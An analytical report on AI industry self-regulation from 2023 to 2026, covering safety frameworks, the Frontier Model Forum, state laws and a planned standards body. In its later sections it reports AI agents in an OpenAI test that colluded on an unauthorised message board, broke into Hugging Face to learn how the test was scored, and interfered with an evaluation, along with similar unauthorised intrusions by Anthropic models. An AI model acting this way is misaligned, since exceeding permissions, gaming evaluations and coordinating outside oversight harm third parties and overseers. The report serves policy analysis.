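The frameworks impose no penalties, but Amodei (2026) thinks competition for staff can partly take the place of penalties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he explains that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" is a plausible incentive where skilled researchers are scarce. But it rewards practices that applicants can see from outside, and a company's internal security is mostly invisible to them.

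Anthropic has published some measurements of improvement. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding flaws in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system that did this by October, almost three months early. But Anthropic assessed its own work, and finding more flaws is only a step towards making misuse rarer. Overall, the voluntary frameworks resemble the early, self-assessed version of Responsible Care more than they resemble INPO.

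### Can a forecast replace a disaster?

In the earlier ten-firm example, a safety scheme became worthwhile after a disaster convinced each firm that a rival's accident would cost it $200 million. If all ten firms already believe that, they have the same reason to set up the scheme without a disaster.

Self-regulation based on a forecast can fail if only some firms find the forecast convincing and the others refuse to join. Suppose each member pays $10 million for safeguards and saves $5 million on its own accidents, plus $2 million for each other member. With four members, each comes out $1 million ahead. With three, each loses $1 million, even though they believe the forecast as strongly as before. This problem is less likely after a disaster, which tends to change every firm's estimate of the risk at about the same time.

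AI companies disagreed about the forecast. No leader of Meta signed the 2023 statement, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears of extinction. Meta still published a framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul. A company can therefore adopt a framework without sharing the forecast, which suggests that government pressure was partly responsible for the frameworks.

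Anthropic had hoped that evidence would settle such disagreements. When a model reached a dangerous threshold, the company would apply its own safeguards and use the test results to persuade other developers and governments to act. In a review of its first two and a half years under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this had mostly not happened, because the results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, which leaves much more room for argument than a core meltdown does.

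Even a widely shared forecast does not remove the temptation to free ride. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI progress might outpace people's ability to control it. They said each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

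### What happened to the promises

The second weakness of a forecast is that a company can revise it once acting on it becomes expensive. The companies have changed all three frameworks, tightening some commitments and loosening others.

| Framework | Changes that tightened it | Changes that loosened it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases (February 2026) | Security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders at the ASL-3 level (May 2025); promise to pause dropped (February 2026) |
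| OpenAI, December 2023 | Reports on whether safeguards are strong enough (April 2025) | Mass persuasion no longer a tracked danger; safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Deceptive AI added (February 2025); harmful manipulation added and more internal uses covered (September 2025) | Security levels recast as recommendations for the whole industry (February 2025) |

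Companies also missed commitments outright. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which mattered little. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Google called the early release experimental, but 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.

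The most revealing changes came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy. The original, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The new version dropped that promise and listed what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thought the whole industry should do. The most demanding security measures moved to the second list. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

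Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the promise is the collective problem in the ten-firm example. If one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is reasonable, but it applied as much in 2023 as in 2026. Anthropic wrote that the situation covered by the promise had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before having to act on it.

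Defenders point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, which GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also stresses in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks that making such specific promises was a mistake, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Even so, outsiders now have less reason to rely on the company's next promise. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

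Anthropic weakened its promise during the same months that its forecast grew more alarming. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, also moved their predicted dates earlier. The most bullish of them had recently given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The February revision therefore gives little support to the worry that companies will persuade themselves the danger isn't real. They may still believe in it but decline to take precautions that their rivals avoid.

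### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although the company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay.

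Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

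The November delay is at most a partial counterexample to the claim about founding disasters. Anthropic accepted a real commercial cost without an accident, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident directly caused the delay, but the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July had helped persuade him to order it. His September essay gave them as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with the accelerating pace of AI research. He wrote there that every frontier company should act as if the break-ins had happened to it, and that Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents of its own.

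By contrast, OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into another firm's systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The other company later delayed a project, partly because it had seen OpenAI's breach.

The six-week delay probably gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports AI Futures Project modelling in which it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic continued it. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about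 two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not independent confirmation.

These estimates measure only the delay to AI capabilities, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment. If the six weeks made the weights much harder to steal, the estimates would not include that benefit. Nobody outside the company has yet published a measurement of it.

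A harder objection is that nothing obliged Anthropic to do this or obliges it to do so again. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at the company, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for everyone to slow down. A short delay hurts a leader less than a company struggling to catch up. The episode is good evidence that a forecast, together with somebody else's accident, can move one firm to act, but not that a forecast can hold a whole industry to a common rule.

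### Three states make frameworks or audits compulsory

California, New York and Illinois also acted before any catastrophe. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

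New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

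The governor of Illinois signed that law in July 2026, the month of the break-ins, but the break-ins did not prompt it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already counted it among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Amodei wrote that the company had at first sought only disclosure laws because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might therefore have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding safety standards.

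That history points to a limit on what a forecast can achieve in law. California's SB 53 makes a company keep to its published framework, but it does not say how safe the framework must be, and a company may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. In 1982 John Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation, described a stricter arrangement called "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government enforces them, but a regulator must approve the rules first. California does not require that approval. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, and the law did not stop it from dropping its promise to pause, which it did eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The maximum fine is also small, at no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

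The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a ready model for new laws, but those laws make the frameworks harder to use as evidence about self-regulation. Until the end of 2025, a company that published and followed a framework did so voluntarily, though under some threat of regulation. Since then, Californian law has required some of what looks like voluntary restraint.

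## How AI companies responded together to failures, 2023 to June 2026

Each safety framework belongs to one company, but the developers also have a main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced this non-profit on 26 July 2023, five days after making voluntary commitments at the White House. No AI disaster prompted it. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the founders said the Forum would support safety research, identify good practice and set up secure ways to share information about risks.

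Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is the most notable American company that is not a member, and DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France are also outside.

### What the Forum asks of its members

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. It must also show that it has safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, support outside research, and promise to help fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum has announced no inspections to check that members still meet these entry conditions and no penalties for members that don't.

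The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. INPO's founders planned to spend $11 million a year in 1979, when a dollar bought about four times as much. The Forum's budget is enough to bring experts together and publish guidance, but hardly enough to run an inspectorate.

The Forum's board has one representative from each member company, and four of the six work in policy or public affairs. INPO's board includes chief executives. The Forum's founders promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but the annual report lists only the six company representatives.

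More money has gone through the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Developers outside the Forum can use the test too, so the fund has paid for something that a single company had little reason to provide for its rivals.

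In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and dangerous new capabilities. Sharing is voluntary. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

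Outsiders cannot judge how well this mechanism works. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that there are "very few public details" about it. INPO is also secretive, but it checks that members act on its most serious warnings.

The Forum, which has never presented itself as a regulator, passes none of the four tests of substance. Its technical reports on testing and safeguards are advice, and it does not inspect or punish its members. It reports grants, publications and agreements, none of which shows whether members' models have become harder to misuse. Later in 2026 it released a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which could eventually help to measure that.

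### Six failures and who responded

The table covers six problems that arose between 2023 and June 2026. Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, was a warning about future harm rather than a failure in the ordinary sense.

| Problem | Company's own response | Court or government | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's handling of personal data, March 2023 | OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access in April with new privacy controls | Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data (March 2023) | None; the Forum did not yet exist |
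| Suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, 2024–2025 | Character.AI hired safety staff (2024); OpenAI added parental controls (September 2025) | Lawsuits (October 2024, August 2025); federal inquiry (September 2025); Californian law (October 2025) | None from the Forum |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025, and sexualised images of real people, from December 2025 | xAI removed posts and apologised (July 2025), then restricted image editing (January 2026) | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time; Britain, the EU and California opened investigations (January 2026) | None from the Forum; xAI was not a member |
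| Hackers' use of models, from 2024 | OpenAI (from February 2024), Anthropic and Google (2025) published reports on misuse | Hearing in the US House (June 2026) | Agreement to share information on threats (March 2025) |
| Copying of American models by Chinese rivals, early 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each raised the alarm (February 2026) | OpenAI took its complaint to a House committee (February 2026) | Members shared information through the Forum (reported April 2026) |
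| Mythos's ability to find software flaws, April 2026 | Anthropic gave selected defenders early access | US government extended voluntary testing to three more developers (May 2026) | Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic's programme |

The deaths of young users led to the widest legal response. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company then announced it had recruited more safety engineers and new managers for user safety and content rules. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian later sued OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children, and California passed a law on companion chatbots.

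Hackers' misuse of AI drew a quieter response, mostly from the developers themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts and alerted victims and the authorities. The Forum's agreement gave companies a channel for warning one another, but because it is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a warning has ever stopped an attack.

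Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to AI incidents on a much larger scale, using a language model to extract and classify the responses described in thousands of media articles from three public databases. Between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified articles mentioned at least one response from a group that includes restricting a product, legal or regulatory action, compensation and denial. This fits the table, but the classification has no separate category for joint action by competitors, so it cannot show how rare such action was. The study also counts announced measures without checking whether companies carried them out.

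The companies sometimes made joint promises outside the Forum's main work. In February 2024, 20 technology companies pledged to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and in April ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to design their systems to prevent the production of child sexual abuse material. Neither pledge created a body to inspect compliance. xAI was not among the ten, and the output of its chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal less than two years later.

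### Why the companies cooperated on some problems

The Forum's members worked together most visibly against outsiders who were attacking or copying their models. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) called their work against copying a "rare collaboration". The copying method, adversarial distillation, means asking a strong model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

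This kind of cooperation largely avoids the free-rider problem, because a company can easily share a warning about fraudulent accounts and can expect useful warnings in return. Each developer also protects its own business by keeping out anyone trying to copy its models.

There is also a safety argument for stopping distillation. The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier then releases its model openly, criminals can use those abilities freely. The argument is sound, but commercial interest alone would probably have made the companies cooperate, so this case provides little evidence about whether they would make sacrifices for the public's benefit.

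Protecting teenagers or restricting sexualised images, by contrast, may require a developer to make its own product less engaging or turn away paying users. These problems also fell largely outside the Forum's work, which concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. This focus is reasonable for a small organisation, but it meant that the failures that most angered the public put little pressure on the Forum to become stronger.

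Mythos did fall within its scope. Anthropic decided on its own to hold back a general release, and its Project Glasswing programme gave organisations that maintain important software a chance to find and fix flaws first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part mainly as companies with software to protect. The cooperation was useful, but it did not bind any of them to treat their own next model the same way.

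Meserole argued that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025 researchers had forecast that the best score on a standard test of software engineering would reach 87 per cent by early 2026. Leading models began 2026 at around 80 per cent, and Mythos scored 93. But if the trend was that clear, the members had time to agree in advance on when to hold back a model with such skills. They had left that decision to each company.

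In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release, bringing the number of participating developers to five, according to AI Law Wiki's *Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access* (2026). The government thus gained the cooperation of xAI, which had stayed out of the industry's own body, the Forum, for almost three years.

### Did one company's failure hurt the others?

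People seem ready to blame AI in general for what one system does. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, described as either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to excuse its delays. The average rating of how likely chatbots in general were to behave immorally, on a seven-point scale, was 3.93 after this story and 2.74 after a harmless one. Opinions of human assistants worsened by a similar amount.

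In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people gave their opinions of all AIs or all humans. The misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people think AIs are more alike than humans are.

This is good evidence that blame can spread, but weak evidence that companies share a reputation. The participants read about an invented assistant rather than a well-known company's product, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Someone could think worse of chatbots after reading about Grok and still consider ChatGPT safer.

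Share prices are less useful evidence here than they were for the chemical industry, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in this period, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earned most of their money from other products. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles and found that the relationship between AI-risk news and stock returns varied with the kind of risk. Barnett and King tracked rivals' share prices after chemical accidents, but the 2026 paper did not do the same for AI, so it does not show whether one developer's failure affects its rivals' share prices.

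How officials and courts assigned blame is more direct evidence, and it is mixed. Investigations of Grok's images focused on xAI and its sister company X, and other developers could point to their own stricter rules. But after the teenagers' deaths, the federal inquiry covered seven companies, and California's law applied to companion chatbots generally. A company could therefore face new legal duties because of a rival's product, even if it lost no customers.

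Courts sometimes held users responsible for AI errors, rather than the developer or its industry. In June 2023 an American judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Popchanovska and colleagues cite later tests that found the same weakness across general-purpose models, which gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of checkable questions about federal court cases.

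Shared reputation probably had only a weak effect. None of these failures convinced the leading developers that one more mistake by a rival could end their industry, as nuclear operators believed after Three Mile Island. The developers had more reason to distance themselves from a careless competitor than to pay to inspect it.

### The Forum's account and its critics

The Forum's leaders present it as having acted before the danger arrived. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had done its work "in anticipation of the AI capabilities we see today". He named its main achievements as the information-sharing agreement, more than $10 million in research funding and new risk-management practices. The first two are real achievements for a small organisation. The third is harder to credit to the Forum, because Anthropic published its safety framework only weeks after the Forum was announced, and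 governments pressed other companies to write theirs.

Critics doubted the Forum from the start. In July 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* suggested it might be the first true AI lobby (Confino, 2023), and Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called it "mostly symbolic" because nobody could enforce its rules. The lobbying charge now looks weak, because the Forum has a policy against lobbying and its members can lobby for themselves, but nobody could enforce the Forum's rules three years later either.

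Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. He proposes that Congress provide all three. Under his proposal, a developer whose model scored above a set limit on a biological-risk test would have to complete further tests before release. If it did not, the Forum could fine it or suspend the model. The proposal would also cover developers that have not joined the Forum, which the Forum cannot do now.

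Some of the companies outside the Forum are among the weakest performers on safety. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belongs to the Forum. This is the reverse of the adverse selection that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care. The grades reflect reviewers' judgements rather than measured harm, but they suggest that the Forum's entry rules have not mainly attracted companies that want to use membership to hide poor safety practices. The Forum's weakness is that it has no influence over companies that do not join.

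Observers disagree even about information sharing, the Forum's strongest activity. Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new institutions, because trusted relationships already existed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), published a month later, still found an information-sharing gap and proposed a dedicated centre like those in banking and other vital industries. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that by late September three of the Forum's four founders were planning a stronger, separate body modelled on FINRA.

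## The AI agent break-ins of July 2026 and the planned standards body

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also interfered with an evaluation on 19 July from inside OpenAI's research computers.

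No one is known to have been injured in the break-in, but it was alarming because hundreds of agents had worked together on something their developer did not want. Other companies besides OpenAI had similar problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and Meta disclosed a testing incident in August.

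Two months later, the three leading American developers were planning a joint standards body. The idea for it came before the break-ins, although the timing resembles that of INPO, which nuclear operators founded in 1979 within months of Three Mile Island.

### Proposals that came first

Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, had already changed the politics of AI in the spring. In May the White House drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the government vet their models. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Trump backed off after last-minute lobbying by Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser. Trump signed an order on advanced AI at the start of June. A day later OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, which Khan examined provision by provision.

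The government also showed that it could act without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the trigger was a technique for bypassing the safeguards that kept Fable's users from accessing Mythos's full hacking abilities. Every developer could now see that Washington might take its best product off the market at short notice, a threat that did not arise from the break-ins.

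In the same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) set out a plan for a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Industry would pay for it, a federal department would supervise it, and its board would mix independent directors with company representatives. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. Once the organisation had agreed on technical standards, auditors would test the models too. Google cited two precedents, NERC for the electric grid and FINRA for brokers, and linked to the essay in which Thomas had proposed that AI companies regulate one another.

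On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in his own name in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His standards body would set thresholds on a set of tests, and any model that exceeded them would count as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. Once the body's assessments proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would eventually write secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to the questions. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

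Hassabis did not mention the break-ins. He told Axios that he was already in talks with the administration and hoped the body would be working within months, ideally "before year-end". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) linked the administration's new interest in regulation to the scare over Mythos.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same model, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). By 21 July, Sacks, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had all spoken favourably of the idea, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, a government agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared it to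 the Federal Aviation Administration.

The break-in was public knowledge by 28 July, when Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* what it meant for Google's proposal. Hassabis may have heard of it privately before he published, but that would matter little because his own company had proposed the same basic design in June.

### FINRA

FINRA grew out of a disaster, though slowly. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and left the stock exchanges to police their own members under its supervision. But thousands of brokers traded outside the exchanges, and the SEC could not easily inspect them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those brokers form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered the next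 year. William O. Douglas, then chair of the SEC, described the government's part in self-regulation as keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

The law also gave brokers a reason to join by letting the NASD forbid its members to sell to non-members at trade prices. Brokers outside the association had to pay what the public paid, and few could make a living that way. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public, and in 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

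FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, and that members' fees fund it. FINRA sends its own examiners into firms, and it can fine brokers or bar them from the industry for life. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can inspect FINRA itself.

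The NASD still missed a serious abuse by its own members. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many of the most popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding odd eighths keeps the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which earns the dealer more on each trade. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against two dozen firms, and in 1996 the SEC formally censured the NASD for failing to police its market. The NASD then had to separate its regulatory work from its market business and give outsiders a larger say. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because the price data was public. They could not have done the same with INPO's ratings, which are secret. Under Google's plan, outsiders would not see the audit reports on AI developers either, because the auditors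 would submit them in confidence, after the company had had a chance to respond.

### The companies go ahead without a supervisor

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. The three companies were already discussing a joint body before he published it, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

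OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and credited the idea to Hassabis. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that two researchers had by then publicly warned of disaster after leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes".

The companies had wanted a federal agency to supervise the body, but that part of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to open the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

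The White House produced a different document five days later. On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its contents. Each company promises four layers of control over its frontier models:

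1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

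Banks similarly separate the people who run a control from those who judge it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it and one person to take charge. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this committee as a board to oversee AI safety.

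### Which steps the break-ins caused

| Date in 2026 | Step | Likely role of the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| June | Google proposes a supervised industry regulator | None |
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | None |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a standards body | None visible |
| 17 July | Report of a Treasury-backed plan | Probably none |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and joint testing | One of his two stated reasons |
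| 15 September | OpenAI confirms joint work | Probably added urgency |
| 24 September | Report that the body will go ahead without government | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord | Strong, at least on its wording |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct cause |
| 4 December | Report that the EU plans investigations | Direct cause, with Anthropic's own incidents |

Of the joint measures, the accord most clearly reflects the summer's events. Its first layer covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links that language to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls the accord Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

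The case that the break-ins drove the plan for a standards body is weaker, because the plan became neither faster nor stronger after July. Hassabis had hoped for a working body by the end of the year, but the September plan allowed for a start in 2027. The July version had a federal supervisor and a path to compulsory testing, but the supervisor was gone by late September. The break-ins may still have kept the companies in the talks after the executive order stalled, when they could have dropped the idea, but nobody outside the talks can be sure.

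The break-ins may have given an existing proposal new support, as the Deepwater Horizon spill did. But in 2010 the offshore regulator got the strict version of its rule, while the AI companies have so far had to accept a looser version of theirs.

### The planned Authority and the four tests

According to Stan, news reports in September said the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The table compares the planned Authority with the body it was modelled on.

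| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law | Three founders; no law makes others join |
| Rules | Binding, mostly with SEC approval | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Inspection | Its own examiners | Auditors that it certifies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the industry | Not set out |
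| Government supervisor | SEC | None |

The companies' target date had not passed in early December, so the tests can be applied only to this outline. The Authority would have common standards, which the developers' separate safety frameworks do not provide, but it is unclear whether those standards would be binding. Certified auditors could provide real inspection, but they may depend on the companies they audit, as in offshore drilling. The outline states no penalties, so the Authority fails the third test for now, and it has no record yet by which to judge improvement.

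The White House accord does worse on the same tests. The companies agreed on four layers of control, but each designs its own controls. The third layer requires an outside check, but each company picks its own auditor, and the passages quoted in news reports don't require it to publish the result. The committees of independent directors could be useful if they hire their own advisers and insist on hearing bad news. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to.

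The list of signatories is some evidence that the accord demands little. Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed two weeks after calling talk of catastrophe "irresponsible", and Zuckerberg signed after fighting even voluntary government vetting in May. Musk also signed, though his company xAI has never joined the Frontier Model Forum. The accord may be a useful start, as Amodei called it, but a document that people with such different views of the danger can all accept is unlikely to force any of them to do something expensive.

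### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of an industry body argue that a government agency would be too slow and have too little expertise. Google points out that its proposed organisation could pay market salaries, and so compete with developers for the few people able to test the best models. Hassabis proposes that it revise its tests about every quarter. Legislators could hardly amend a statute that often, and an agency that must publish each draft rule and wait for comments could hardly keep up either. The history of the nuclear industry supports the argument, since INPO examined management questions that federal inspectors had largely left alone.

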